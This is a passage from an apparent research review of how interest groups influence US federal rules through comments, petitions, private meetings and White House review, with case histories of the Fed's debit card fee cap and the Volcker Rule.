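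Coalitions of different kinds of organisation, such as a company like Sony working with an advocacy group like the American Civil Liberties Union, were much more successful than others. Coalitions did no better if they crossed party lines, included businesses or had more money.

Agencies may value an argument more when unlike groups agree on it. But groups as different as Sony and the ACLU will probably form a coalition only around proposals that few people oppose, which an agency can adopt with little backlash. If so, a coalition's diversity may partly be a sign that its request was easy to grant.

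Dwidar's finding on money also seems to contradict Carpenter and co-authors, but the studies differ in so many ways that both may be right. Dwidar studied groups that lobbied together in many fields, most often health. Nonprofits and advocacy groups formed the most coalitions, and businesses and unions the fewest. Money may matter less to groups that can share the cost of a good comment, or it may matter more in finance than in health.

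Dwidar and Thomas, in *The Limits of the Revolving Door*, used a similar method to test whether hiring former government officials as lobbyists helps interest groups influence rules. They expected it to help, particularly when the officials came from agencies, because rulemaking is technical and former officials know how it works. They collected about 2,000 comments that a national sample of interest groups submitted from 2000 to 2016, matched them with lobbying registrations, and used plagiarism-detection software to measure the overlap between each comment and the final rule. They found no evidence of a connection between hiring former officials and success in influencing rules.

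This result is surprising because Baumgartner and colleagues, whose research Dwidar and Thomas review, found that hiring a former official was among the most consistent predictors of lobbying success. One possible explanation is that agency staff judge a comment by its content, and a good lawyer can write a good comment without having worked in government. Former officials may be most useful for knowing whom to call and when, and phone calls leave no text for researchers to compare with the final rule. Dwidar and Thomas conclude that rulemaking may be more democratically legitimate than critics fear. That seems too generous, since they tested only written comments, where personal connections should matter least.

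Their result also doesn't cover people who move from industry into an agency. Gormley (1979), whom they cite, studied members of the Federal Communications Commission and found that those who had worked in broadcasting were more likely to side with the industry. A regulator who comes from an industry may share its views without being lobbied.

### Acknowledgements, clarifications and real changes

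Agencies read and answer comments, but often without changing their rules in response. Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) traced the binding text of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. According to Tran and colleagues' summary, it found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to that text. Agencies often cited comments that they ended up rejecting, particularly those from well-resourced groups.

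Love's explanation is that agencies acknowledge comments to protect themselves in court while keeping control of the policy. As Pierce predicted, the threat of litigation seems to make agencies spend effort on regulated firms' comments. But agencies may concede less than Pierce expected, because a careful answer seems to substitute for a concession. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research that found organised interests submitting enormous comments, apparently to fill the record for later lawsuits, while individuals mostly sent mass comments with little new information.

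Citations are therefore a poor measure of influence, and using them would exaggerate the influence of wealthy groups most. The remaining third does not measure influence either, because an agency may cite a comment to support a change it had already decided to make.

Even a real change to the text may be minor. The Mercatus Center paper on economically important rules reports that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify the language succeeded more than half the time, significantly more often than requests to change the policy. Agencies wrote their most detailed replies to comments about the rule's legal basis but rarely changed the policy because of them. Love later found the same pattern in a much larger sample.

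Many studies count every request equally, which makes their success rates close to meaningless for detecting capture. If a manufacturer asks NHTSA to define "door" more clearly and to exempt pickup trucks, and NHTSA only clarifies the definition, these studies would record one win and one loss, for a success rate of 50%. But the exemption might have been worth a hundred times more than the definition.

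### Changes that nobody asked for

Agencies change their proposals a great deal before issuing final rules. Leahey, in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, argues that researchers should track the individual instructions that tell someone what they must, must not or may do, instead of comparing whole documents. By this count, about two-thirds of the proposed obligations did not survive. But the method matches obligations by their grammar, so it can count a duty as dropped when the agency has only reworded it.

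Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, tried to fix this and to connect each obligation to the comments about it. They studied 36 EPA rulemakings from 2010 to 2022, with 70,075 usable comments. A language model checked the list of obligations in each proposal and matched comments to the obligations they addressed. Fan and Yao then read samples without seeing the model's answers, and mostly agreed with it.

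Fan and Yao obtained 12,243 proposed obligations from the 29 rulemakings where the method worked. The EPA revised 69.0% of those that five or more commenters had addressed, and 51.5% of the rest. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, the relationship was weaker and no longer statistically significant. Commented-on obligations had 1.54 times the odds of revision, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 2.87, so the data are compatible with a large effect or with none.

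A gap like theirs could appear even if comments had no effect. In an invented example, two rules have 100 obligations each. One is controversial, and the agency revises 80% of its obligations whatever anyone says. The other is routine, and the agency revises 40%. Nearly all the comments are about the controversial rule.

| | Commented-on obligations | Of these, revised | Other obligations | Of these, revised |
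|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial rule | 20 | 16 (80%) | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| Routine rule | 5 | 2 (40%) | 95 | 38 (40%) |
| Both together | 25 | 18 (72%) | 175 | 102 (58%) |

Within each rule, comments make no difference. But when a researcher pools the two rules, obligations that drew comments are 14 percentage points more likely to change, only because comments and revisions both cluster in the controversial rule. Any study that compares across rules, including Yackee and Yackee's, can have this problem unless it accounts for how contentious each rule was.

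Most of the revisions that Fan and Yao found were to obligations that no commenter had addressed. Agencies evidently rewrite proposals for many other reasons, such as White House review, a change of mind within the agency or minor corrections by lawyers. Private lobbying could be another, but it can't be distinguished from the rest in the data.

The EPA was also about as likely to revise an obligation that commenters opposed as one they supported. It revised 62.3% of the obligations that at least one commenter opposed and 68.3% of those that at least one supported, a gap that could easily be chance. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an agency adds up the comments on each side. It doesn't show that agencies ignore what commenters want, though, because "revised" covers changes in either direction. If a supporter asks for a stricter limit and an opponent asks for a looser one, a change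 either way counts as a revision for both.

Fan and Yao also examined 116 heavily commented obligations that the EPA had either reworded or substantively altered. Most commenters were organisations rather than individuals on 87% of the obligations with only editorial changes, but on 57% of those with substantive changes. A simple theory of capture would predict the reverse. But "organisations" here include environmental groups as well as companies, and Fan and Yao had to guess which commenters were organisations from the comments' titles because the data omitted names. They had also chosen rules that attracted unusual attention, where an agency has the most reason to be careful about favouring anyone.

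### Mass comment campaigns

Some dockets contain hundreds of thousands of comments, most of them copies. *Where's the Spam?* (2019) defines a mass comment campaign as a set of identical or nearly identical comments sponsored by an organisation and submitted by its members and supporters.

In *Public Pressure*, Judge-Lord used text matching to trace millions of comments from 2005 to 2020 to the groups behind them. He found that 100 advocacy organisations had mobilised over 80% of all comments, and most of the 100 belonged to the same public interest coalitions. Campaigns that passed off a private interest as a popular movement were rare, and almost all were responses to a large campaign by a public interest group. This partly answers Olson, since scattered people do take part in large numbers when an organisation makes it easy enough, but only on the few rules that these organisations pick.

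Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* describes a study by Steven Balla and colleagues of 22 EPA rules and 1,049 campaigns aimed at them. The EPA was more likely to refer to interest groups' detailed comments than to form letters. Several kinds of changes to the rules, such as which businesses they covered and when they took effect, also matched the requests in detailed comments better than those in form letters. Balla and colleagues concluded that legal requirements mattered more than political pressure, because form letters seldom contain anything the law requires an agency to consider.

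Judge-Lord objects that this is the wrong comparison. The Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, may send the EPA a long legal comment and also get 50,000 supporters to send a form letter. The form letter is meant to make the EPA take the legal comment more seriously by showing that people care, not to persuade its engineers of anything. If that works, a study comparing the two would attribute the whole effect to the legal comment.

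Judge-Lord therefore grouped comments into coalitions, hand-coded a random sample of rules for whether each coalition got what it wanted, and tested whether campaigns helped. Judge-Lord found little evidence that they helped directly. That may be because groups decide whether to campaign based on their chances of winning. If they save campaigns for fights they expect to lose, campaigns could help and still be associated with losing.

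Campaigns seem more likely to work through Congress. In the *Conclusion* to the same research, Judge-Lord reports that large campaigns and involvement by members of Congress tend to go together, and that coalitions with more members of Congress on their side win more often. But legislators who write to agencies side disproportionately with business-led coalitions, so the groups that run most of the campaigns may bring in more opponents than supporters when they attract Congress's attention.

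*Why Comment?* (Kinnard 2026) gives some reason to doubt that agencies simply obey powerful legislators. In data on SEC rules from 2010 to 2022, committee chairs and majority-party members got no better response to their comments than other legislators, and the SEC responded more to higher-quality comments. But Kinnard measured response by citations, which Love has shown to be a poor guide to whether anything changed, so an agency might cite the best-argued letter and still do what the committee chair wants.

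Judge-Lord also studied groups with much less money than the Sierra Club. *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* covers a random sample of 182 rulemakings. Tribal governments and community groups from polluted areas were among the least successful commenters at getting the substance of what they wanted, as Carpenter and co-authors' findings on wealth would suggest. This evidence comes from well outside finance.

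### Petitions to start, change or repeal a rule

Everything so far concerns rules that an agency had already decided to propose. The APA also lets anyone petition an agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule. Unlike comments, petitions reveal something about the earlier decision of what to regulate. Since *Massachusetts v. EPA*, a 2007 Supreme Court decision about greenhouse gases from cars, a petitioner can sue if the agency refuses for arbitrary reasons.

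*Capturing the Regulatory Agenda* (Walters 2019) opens with a petition that looks like capture. In 2015, after a huge spill in Tennessee, the EPA issued a rule on coal ash, the toxic waste from coal-fired power stations. In May 2017, a few months after a new president took office, a consortium of electric utilities petitioned the EPA to reconsider the rule. The agency agreed in September, proposed a weaker version in March 2018, and finalized it that July. The change allegedly saved the industry $28 million to $31 million a year.

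The utilities asked for the change, and the agency made it within 14 months, but it is unclear whether they influenced the decision. The new administration was already rolling back environmental rules, so the EPA might well have weakened this one without a petition. Establishing capture would also require showing that the weaker rule left the public worse off, even after counting the savings.

To find out how typical such cases are, Walters collected every rulemaking petition sent to three agencies outside the environmental field from 2000 to early 2016. (The EPA doesn't keep adequate public records of its petitions.) Businesses petitioned more than others by some measures, but Walters found little evidence of full-scale capture. The content of a petition appeared to matter more to the agencies than who sent it. They tended to accept small, technical changes that updated a rule or made it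 easier to comply with, and to ignore ambitious requests. They were especially likely to ignore petitions that would have helped one firm shut out its competitors.

That counts against Stigler's picture, in which industry acquires regulation to control entry, but less clearly against corrosive capture. Businesses mostly ask agencies to soften existing rules, while other petitioners almost always ask for new regulation of business. An agency that prefers small adjustments to large new programmes will therefore do more for businesses, even if it treats every petitioner alike, and Walters acknowledges that regulated firms probably get most of the benefit. A long series of reasonable small concessions could also add up to a much weaker rule. We can't find out whether that happens from Walters's analysis, which treats each petition separately, because we would need to follow a single rule through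 many petitions.

Petitions also show only part of the effort to influence what agencies regulate, because a company that wants an agency to leave it alone has no reason to file one.

### What a comparison of proposal and final rule misses

The largest gap in comment studies is that they miss lobbying that blocks all or part of a rule before the agency proposes it. If manufacturers persuade NHTSA to leave pickup trucks out of the draft door standard, the proposal and the final rule will both exclude pickup trucks, and a researcher will record no change. Safety groups may then ask for their inclusion and fail, while manufacturers may get what they want without asking for anything in their comments. Comment studies will therefore tend to understate industry's influence when its most important lobbying happens before the proposal.

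Libgober's model is about what agencies propose, but agencies can also choose how readable to make a proposal, with the response in mind. In the interview with the Niskanen Center, Potter describes measuring the length and readability of proposed rules and finding that agencies wrote longer, less readable ones when interest groups were watching closely and courts were likely to get involved. Potter's explanation is that a long, technical document takes opponents more resources to fight. If this works, fewer groups comment, the rule changes less, and a researcher may conclude that nobody had much to object to. In this case the agency is protecting its own policy from lobbyists, which is roughly the opposite of capture.

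Counting changes is also a poor way to measure how much they matter. A single added phrase that limits the door standard to manufacturers selling more than 10,000 cars a year would count as one change among hundreds, and would barely affect a software measure of how much of the text is new. A complete rewrite of the reporting instructions would score far higher, though it might have no practical effect. Carve-outs are often short, so studies that rely on the quantity of changed text are likely to miss the ones that matter most. Finding them usually requires reading one rule closely and knowing the industry.

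Some rules never go through public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process* (2025) reports that the administration repeatedly bypassed notice and comment when creating or repealing rules. In one case, the president declared in an executive order that no comment period was needed to loosen limits on water flow from showerheads. If agencies skip the process mainly for controversial repeals, the rules that researchers can study through comments will become less representative.

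Finally, companies that write comments also meet officials in private. Libgober notes that regulated firms use both meetings and comments more than other groups do. A manufacturer might ask NHTSA for a change by phone in March and repeat the request in writing in June. If NHTSA then changes the rule, a study of comments will attribute the change to the letter, even if the agency had already decided in April.

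## Records of private meetings with agencies and the White House

In the autumn of 2010, Federal Reserve staff were deciding how to limit the fees that banks earn when customers pay by debit card. The Dodd-Frank Act required the fees to be reasonable but didn't specify how to limit them. The Fed could have written standards for the card networks to apply themselves, or listed the costs that banks could recover and let the networks set the rates. Merchants wanted a price ceiling close to zero. The staff had chosen a ceiling of 12 cents per transaction by the time the public saw a proposal.

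Several of the Fed's own governors were uneasy about setting prices. Banks fought the idea, the Fed received 11,000 comments, and a repeal bill nearly passed the Senate. Libgober attributes the ceiling's survival largely to the work the staff had already put into it, including a survey of 131 banks' costs. The opposition did raise the final ceiling to about 21 cents, 75% higher than the proposal. But by then people were arguing about how high the ceiling should be, and the other methods were no longer being considered.

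Lobbyists had been meeting the people who made that early choice. The official in charge of the rule and two senior colleagues attended more than half of the meetings with outsiders while they were developing it. Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, attended one. Comments come later, when the staff have less freedom to change the rule, and junior lawyers often read them first. Libgober therefore expects meetings to be worth more to a company than comments.

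Private meetings are hard to study because the law generally doesn't require agencies to record those held before they propose a rule. Researchers have had to rely on logs that some agencies kept voluntarily, a telephone survey, and OIRA's log of its meetings with outsiders.

### Who gets the meetings

The EPA logged many early contacts while writing limits on toxic air pollution from large industrial sites. In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wagner, Barnes and Peters counted the letters, calls and meetings in the dockets of 90 of these rules, nearly all that the agency issued between 1994 and 2009. Each rule covers one industry, such as boat manufacturing or coke ovens, and bases its limits on what the cleanest plants already achieve, so the EPA needs data that the plants hold.

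| Average per rule | Industry | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the proposal | 84 | 0.7 |
| Letters arising from the EPA's requests for information | 86 | None reported |
| Written comments on the proposal | 35 (81% of the total) | 2.4 (4%) |

Industry had about 120 informal contacts for every one that public interest groups had. State regulators had nine informal contacts per rule. Industry commented on every proposal, while public interest groups commented on fewer than half.

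The EPA wanted much of this contact. Wagner and colleagues quote an official, interviewed by Cary Coglianese, who said the agency would write ridiculous rules without it because "we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating". But companies also propose rules themselves. An official at one company described spending about nine months on a 300-page document, including a draft regulation and technical data, and giving it to the EPA before the agency had really started. The official thought it had a tremendous impact.

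Environmental groups focused instead on enforcing deadlines. They bring almost all lawsuits over missed deadlines, and the EPA issued 66 of the 90 rules under court orders that followed such lawsuits. The orders got the rules written, but they may also have made a hurried agency more dependent on whoever already had the data.

After the EPA published its proposals, 83% of the significant changes it made weakened the rules. It rejected about a third of the requests for weaker rules and more than half of the requests for stronger ones. We can learn little from this large tilt about what the earlier meetings achieved, because nobody has drafts from before those meetings to compare with the proposals. The EPA may also have proposed more than it expected to keep, as Shapiro suggests agencies do.

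The law students who coded the changes often disagreed, and they couldn't reliably separate big changes from small ones. Rules with more industry comments had more weakening changes, but this may not show industry influence. Rules with more public interest comments also had more changes in industry's favour, probably because a contentious rule attracts comments from everyone and gives the agency more to revise.

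Major newspapers covered only 12 of these rules, but the Volcker Rule was famous. This part of the Dodd-Frank Act stops banks from trading for their own profit and limits their investments in hedge funds and private equity funds. Congress left many of the definitions to regulators. After the financial crisis, five agencies agreed to publish logs of their meetings about the Act. Krawiec (2013), in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, used these logs to find out who had discussed the Volcker Rule with regulators before it was proposed in October 2011.

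Financial companies, their trade associations and their law firms accounted for 93.1% of the contacts. The other 6.9% were with unions, public interest groups, the senators who sponsored the provision, and others. JPMorgan Chase had 27 contacts, nearly as many as the 31 for everyone outside the industry.

The letters that regulators received at this stage gave the opposite impression, because nearly all of the more than 8,000 came from private individuals. Of the total, 91% were copies of one form letter. The letters that individuals wrote themselves averaged 86 words, and most were furious with the banks. Those from trade associations averaged about 4,000 words and explained how the associations wanted regulators to interpret the statute.

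These meeting figures count appearances, so one large gathering can greatly increase the total. One meeting between the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and a trade association listed people from 27 financial institutions. The Nation's *The Volcker Rule*, covering the three years up to the final rule, reported at least 111 meetings with Wall Street groups and 18 with groups that wanted reform, or about six to one, compared with more than thirteen to one in Krawiec's data. The industry had far more access on either count, and some of it was of a kind that others seldom got. Goldman Sachs's chief executive met the SEC's chair with only two of the chair's senior staff present, while public interest organizations usually came in groups.

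Hedge funds worried about losing banks' investments and asked for a narrow interpretation of the rule, even though it restricted banks competing with them. Regulators heard much the same message from most of the industry, unlike in the debit card dispute.

### Access without victory

The logs directly measure access, meaning which companies officials met. They don't measure influence, which a company has only if officials then write a different rule than they otherwise would have.

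Krawiec and Liu (2015) found in *The Volcker Rule* that much of the lobbying over the rule concerned an exemption for market making. A bank makes a market when it stands ready to buy and sell securities for its customers, which can look a lot like trading for itself. A broad exemption would have been very valuable to the banks. Their greater access does not seem to have settled the outcome. The Nation, a magazine sympathetic to the reformers, concluded that the reformers had "made a real difference" to the final rule despite being vastly outnumbered.

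That is one journalist's verdict, and the final rule might have been even tougher without the banks' meetings. Still, it suggests that the number of meetings is a poor predictor of who wins. The provision's two Senate sponsors and Paul Volcker, the former Fed chairman it was named after, had only 12 contacts with regulators between them, including contacts by their staff. A call from a senator who wrote the law probably matters more than one more bank attending a large meeting.

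The same imbalance appeared in meetings on the Dodd-Frank Act as a whole. Sunlight Foundation's *What the banks' three-year war on Dodd-Frank looks like* (2013) counted 222 for Goldman Sachs. The highest-ranked group in favour of reform came 32nd, with 43. Contact logs may be a weak safeguard, since publishing them doesn't seem to have changed much. An SEC commissioner told the Los Angeles Times, in *Financial reform law offers look at lobbyists' efforts to shape it*, that the meetings were like the ones the agency had always had.

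### A survey of lobbying before the proposal

To judge whether access led to influence, a researcher needs some idea of what the agency was planning before the lobbying. *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (Yackee, 2012) gets this from advance notices, in which an agency says what it may regulate and asks for views. It studies 19 rules that began with such a notice at seven transport agencies, including NHTSA and the Coast Guard. The agencies finished 12 of the rules and withdrew seven.

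Coders compared each advance notice with what the agency published next, either a proposal or a notice of withdrawal. As in a study of comments, they scored which way the agency had moved and which way each commenter had wanted it to move. They counted a commenter as successful if the two scores matched, so a manufacturer that had asked for less regulation succeeded if the agency withdrew a planned safety rule.

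The agencies had received 619 comments on the advance notices. Yackee's team sampled 230 of them and telephoned the commenters, 133 of whom agreed to take part. The interviewers asked whether they had communicated with officials about the rule outside their written comment. Of the 126 who answered, 49 had, mostly face to face. The interviewers then asked those 49 to rate how much difference this contact had made, from 1 (very little) to 5 (a great deal). About half thought the effect was moderate or large.

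People who had private contact with officials were more likely to get what they wanted. Yackee estimated that contact raised the chance from 58% to 82%, after accounting for whether Congress had required the advance notice and whether OIRA had reviewed the proposal. The result held when the analysis included other tactics, such as working through members of Congress. People with private contacts were more likely to have given officials data or draft wording, as we would expect if agencies listen to lobbyists because they need information.

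Yackee then analysed the finished and withdrawn rules separately to study blocking. Private contact raised the estimated chance of success from 64% to 82% on the finished rules and from 43% to 84% on the withdrawn ones. Private lobbying may therefore help most when someone wants to stop a rule altogether.

Yackee calls the evidence on blocking suggestive, which may slightly overstate its strength. The 41 respondents on withdrawn rules represent only seven outcomes, because everyone who commented on the same rule faced the same withdrawal. The analysis also compares these respondents only with each other, so it can show that those who were glad to see a rule go were more likely to have spoken to officials, but not that such conversations make withdrawal more likely. Evidence for that would include more private contact on withdrawn rules than on finished ones. About 49% of respondents on withdrawn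 rules reported a contact, compared with 34% on finished rules, but the difference was not statistically significant.

More people from government than from business reported contacts on withdrawn rules: ten of the 20 came from government and four from businesses. Across all 19 rules, most of the government contacts were with state transport departments, which makes sense because states build the roads and inspect the bridges. So the best quantitative evidence that rules are blocked before they are proposed isn't really evidence that industry blocks them.

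### Whether to believe what lobbyists report

Yackee's survey relies on respondents to remember whether they met an official about a rule and to judge what difference the meeting made. Their answers to the first question are much more trustworthy, because most people can remember a meeting, even if they forget a phone call or two. The effect of a meeting is much harder to know. The interviews took place after the agencies had finished or withdrawn all the rules, so the respondents knew who had won. Winners may have credited their own meetings with the result, and professional lobbyists have a reason to overstate their influence to impress clients.

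This could explain why people who rated their influence highly were also more likely to have got what they wanted. Yackee cites earlier research in which perceived influence closely matched objective measures, but relies mostly on the plain question about contact, which seems the right choice. The coders judged success from documents, so a boastful respondent could not affect the measure of success.

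Government officials gave their contacts an average score of 2.8 out of 5 for influence, nonbusiness groups 2.1 and businesses 1.8. Businesses may have had the least influence on these rules, but they may also have expected more, or played down their influence when talking to a researcher.

The survey would have other problems even if every answer were accurate. Officials may talk mostly to people who already agree with them, so contact could be correlated with success without causing it. Commenters from the Washington area were less likely to take part, so the survey probably underrepresents professional lobbyists. The sample was also drawn from people who commented on an advance notice. If a company persuaded an agency not to publish even the notice, neither the company nor the rule would appear in the sample.

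### What investors thought of the Fed's rules

The Fed had published 904 logs of meetings about the Dodd-Frank Act by April 2018, and 770 of them could be matched to at least one rule. The logs list who attended but are vague about what the lobbyists said. Libgober used share prices to avoid relying on anyone's account of their own influence. Investors react within minutes when the Fed announces a rule, and the change in a company's share price gives a rough estimate of what the rule is worth to that company.

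For example, suppose two similar banks are each worth $100 billion, and only one met Fed staff before the Fed proposed a rule (the figures are invented). In the hour after the announcement, that bank's shares rise by 0.5% and the other's by 0.2%. The difference of 0.3 percentage points is worth $300 million to the first bank's shareholders. Libgober made comparisons like this for 52 proposals and 37 final rules, after adjusting for how much each share price normally moves.

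Companies that had met the Fed before a proposal gained tens of billions of dollars more than expected in the minutes and hours after it came out. They also did better than their most similar competitors that had not met the Fed, though by less. Companies that had commented gained when final rules came out, but similar competitors that hadn't commented gained nearly as much. This may be because comments tend to win changes that help a whole industry, such as a later deadline, while meetings can win something for one company.

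Libgober is confident that the announcements caused the gains but calls it more speculative that the meetings did. A company may ask for a meeting because it has a good argument, which would have succeeded in a letter too. The comparison accounts for the fact that richer companies and those with more legal expertise lobby more, but it can't account for everything that makes a company likely to win. The gains can't establish capture either, because a bank's shares would also rise if the Fed dropped a requirement that protected nobody.

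### Lobbying at the White House

OIRA's meetings come late in the process, after an agency has written its rule. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined 1,526 final rules that OIRA reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. Outsiders lobbied OIRA during the final review of only 126 of them, about 8%.

For each rule that was lobbied on, Haeder and Yackee used plagiarism-detection software to compare the draft the agency sent to OIRA with the version it later published. The agency had already responded to public comments when it sent the draft, so the comparison excludes changes it made because of them. The median rule changed by 11%, and one changed by 86%.

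Haeder and Yackee found that rules changed more when more groups lobbied. Each additional meeting attended only by industry groups was associated with about 2.3 percentage points more change. They found no statistically significant relationship for meetings attended only by public interest groups.

The estimate for public interest groups was larger than the one for business, at about 5 points per meeting, but it was so uncertain that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 11. *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking* (The Regulatory Review, 2020) explains that public interest groups had lobbied unopposed in only a handful of cases. The data therefore don't prove that OIRA listens to business and ignores everyone else, because they can't show how it treats public interest groups that lobby unopposed.

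A percentage also doesn't show which way a rule changed. Haeder and Yackee describe a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule on inhalers. A drug industry group asked OIRA for a later effective date for a common asthma medicine, and the final rule allowed an extra year. In their other example, a union of administrative law judges lobbied against a Social Security rule, and the agency then removed a minimum number of cases judges had to process each year. Other researchers have studied a flavour ban that was removed from an FDA tobacco rule during White House review.

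Haeder and Yackee read the changes and scored their importance, which left their results much the same. They also controlled for each rule's length, its economic significance and how often OIRA had reviewed it. They still describe the result as an association that may not be causal, because lobbyists pick controversial rules, which OIRA may want to change anyway. *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*, from the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, reports that rules with meetings were 29% more likely to change. This simpler figure has the same problem.

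### How the findings fit with the comment studies

Meeting records mostly support what researchers have found in written comments. Businesses take part more than anyone else, agencies often move in the direction businesses ask for, and participants with more resources seem to have more influence. Carpenter and co-authors found that wealthier organisations did better with their comments, and Haeder and Yackee found that rules changed more when professional lobbying firms or major campaign donors had met with OIRA. Access is more unequal than commenting, at least at the EPA, where public interest groups sent 4% of comments but made fewer than 1% of the early informal contacts.

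Libgober's results also support the worry that studies of public comments start too late in the rulemaking process, because the companies that met the Fed early gained an advantage over their competitors and those that only commented apparently did not. These studies may also credit comments with changes that lobbyists won at OIRA.

None of the meeting studies tested whether the people who got meetings had worked for the agency, so they don't answer the question about former officials that Dwidar and Thomas left open.

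The logs have gaps that more careful counting can't fix. The EPA chose which early contacts to record. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, one of the agencies in Krawiec's study, published much less detail than the Fed did. OIRA's log covers meetings about rules under review, so it would not include an AI executive's conversation with the president about whether to regulate at all.

Lobbyists, like the groups that run comment campaigns, also choose which rules to try to influence, so the records could overstate or understate the effect of meetings. Haeder and Yackee tried to correct for this by first modelling which rules attract lobbying, but their model could only use what researchers can observe about a rule, and lobbyists usually know more than that about their chances of winning.

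## Case histories of carve-outs and deleted provisions

With a case history, a researcher can trace one exemption from the first draft to the final text and find out who asked for it, which a count of changes across many rules doesn't allow. But a case history covers only one decision, which usually has several plausible explanations.

### The debit card fee cap

When a customer pays by debit card, the merchant ends up paying a fee to the customer's bank. These fees averaged 44 cents and totalled $16.2 billion in 2009, according to an appeal brief from Linney's Pizza (2026), a merchant suing the Fed over its cap on the fees. The Dodd-Frank Act required the fees to be reasonable and proportional to the bank's costs.

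The Federal Reserve's *December Developments* (2010) summarises the two options in the Fed's proposal. Under the first, a bank could charge 7 cents without justifying it, or up to 12 cents if its costs were that high. Under the second, every bank could charge up to 12 cents. In June 2011 the Federal Reserve (2011) settled on 21 cents plus 0.05% of the purchase, and allowed another cent for banks that took steps against fraud.

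The average debit purchase in 2009 was about $37, so the final cap came to about 23 cents before the fraud allowance, or 11 cents more than the proposal. Across all 37.6 billion debit payments that year, the extra 11 cents would have been worth about $4 billion, but the real gain was smaller because the cap does not apply to banks with less than $10 billion in assets. Banks recovered at the Fed part of what they had lost in Congress, but they still ended up much worse off than before the Act. An event study in PYMNTS's *Background Information From Thought Leaders* puts the fall in merchants' costs at more than $7 billion a year.

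The Financial Services Roundtable (2011), a trade association, told the Fed that its proposal was fundamentally flawed. American Express argued that the Fed had no authority to cap fees and had not analysed the costs and benefits. It also sent a memorandum by Robert Willig, a Princeton economist it had hired.

The Fed took both numbers from its survey of banks. According to Libgober, the cost was 12 cents at the median bank and 21 cents at the 80th percentile. The staff also reconsidered the statute's wording after the comments came in, according to Faegre Drinker's *Fed Issues Final Rule on Debit Fee Cap* (2011), and the final rule let banks count costs that the proposal had left out. The higher cap was especially generous to the biggest banks, whose costs are lowest. The Federal Reserve (2013) found that processing a payment in 2011 cost the median bank 11 cents, excluding fraud, but the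 average across all payments was only 5 cents.

The comments may not have persuaded the Fed. Credit Slips' *The Politics of the Durbin Rulemaking* (2011) notes that the Fed had no new data after December, and that banks had already lobbied it heavily by then. The blog's explanation is that the Fed deals with merchants only on this issue but with banks on nearly everything. American Banker's *Surprise* emphasises political changes. In 2010 banks were fighting many parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, while retailers cared only about card fees. By 2011 the fees were a separate issue, and a proposed cap of 12 cents made the banks' warnings about lost revenue more convincing. The Fed may also have made concessions to head off the repeal bill in the Senate.

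Courts have disagreed about whether the Fed gave banks more than Congress allowed. A judge in Washington struck down the cap in 2013, and an appeals court restored it the next year. In August 2025 a North Dakota judge ruled that the Fed had included a category of costs the statute did not permit, but left the cap in place during the appeal (Consumer Finance Monitor, *ND district court invalidates longstanding debit card interchange rule*, 2025). A Kentucky court rejected Linney's similar challenge the following month. The American Bankers Association is now defending the rule (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA files amicus brief urging Eighth Circuit to reverse vacatur*, 2026). Senator Dick Durbin, who wrote the provision, supports the North Dakota ruling (Office of Senator Dick Durbin, *Durbin Files Amicus Brief*, 2026).

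This case comes closer than most to passing Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because the statute sets a fairly definite standard for the public interest. If the North Dakota judge is right, the Fed moved away from that standard and towards the banks, which had worked hard for such a change. The case still lacks evidence from inside the Fed that the banks' efforts caused the change.

In November 2023 the Fed proposed lowering the cap part of the way back, to 14.4 cents plus 0.04%, with 1.3 cents for fraud prevention. The proposal was still not final when The Green Sheet (2025) wrote about it.

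### What investors thought the changes were worth

Libgober and Carpenter (2018), in *Lobbying with Lawyers*, used share prices to estimate what companies gained from commenting on the Fed's Dodd-Frank rules. They measured how each company's shares moved after an announcement, subtracted the whole market's movement, and ranked the result against those for the same time of day on up to 200 earlier trading days. An ordinary result would rank at the 50th percentile.

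An hour after the Fed announced the final debit card rule, the share performance of companies that had commented ranked at the 64th percentile on average, equivalent to beating 128 of the previous 200 days. Shares in payment companies had fallen by 7% after the proposal and rose by 5% after the final rule.

Libgober and Carpenter combined all the final rules they could study to put a dollar value on commenting. US financial companies that commented ranked between five and 12 percentiles higher than those that did not, depending on the calculation. Moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile is a gain of about 0.12 standard deviations. For a bank worth $100 billion whose shares typically move by 0.5% in an hour (invented figures), that gain would be 0.06%, or $60 million. Adding up such gains for every company and every comment gives $3.2 billion for five percentiles and $7.8 billion for 12.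 These totals cover all the Fed rules in the study, so we can't use them to work out what the higher debit card cap was worth.

The totals could be too low because they leave out trade associations, private companies, and rules announced when the market was closed. They could also be far too high. A higher cap helps every large bank that issues debit cards, including those that didn't comment, and a bank with a big debit card business has more reason to comment. Its shares would then do better than average even if its comment had no effect on the Fed. Libgober and Carpenter raise the related possibility that companies that helped shape the proposal were also more likely to comment on it. Libgober later compared commenters with their close competitors and found little extra gain for commenters, which suggests that this kind of problem is serious.

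Banks got an entire appendix removed from the proposed Volcker Rule. Appendix B listed criteria for telling whether a bank was making a market for customers or trading for itself. Morgan Stanley's comment asked the regulators, in bold type, to delete it, and they did. Among the 30 companies that commented, those the regulators cited on market making ranked about eight percentiles above the others in the hour after the final rule, but with so few companies, that difference could easily be due to chance. Software that looks for shared wording would have missed the concession, because a deletion leaves no words to match.

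### Flavoured e-cigarettes

In 2016 the FDA extended its tobacco powers to e-cigarettes, cigars and other products. Products introduced after February 2007 would need the agency's authorisation, which nearly all e-cigarettes lacked. The FDA therefore planned a grace period in which manufacturers could keep selling while they applied.

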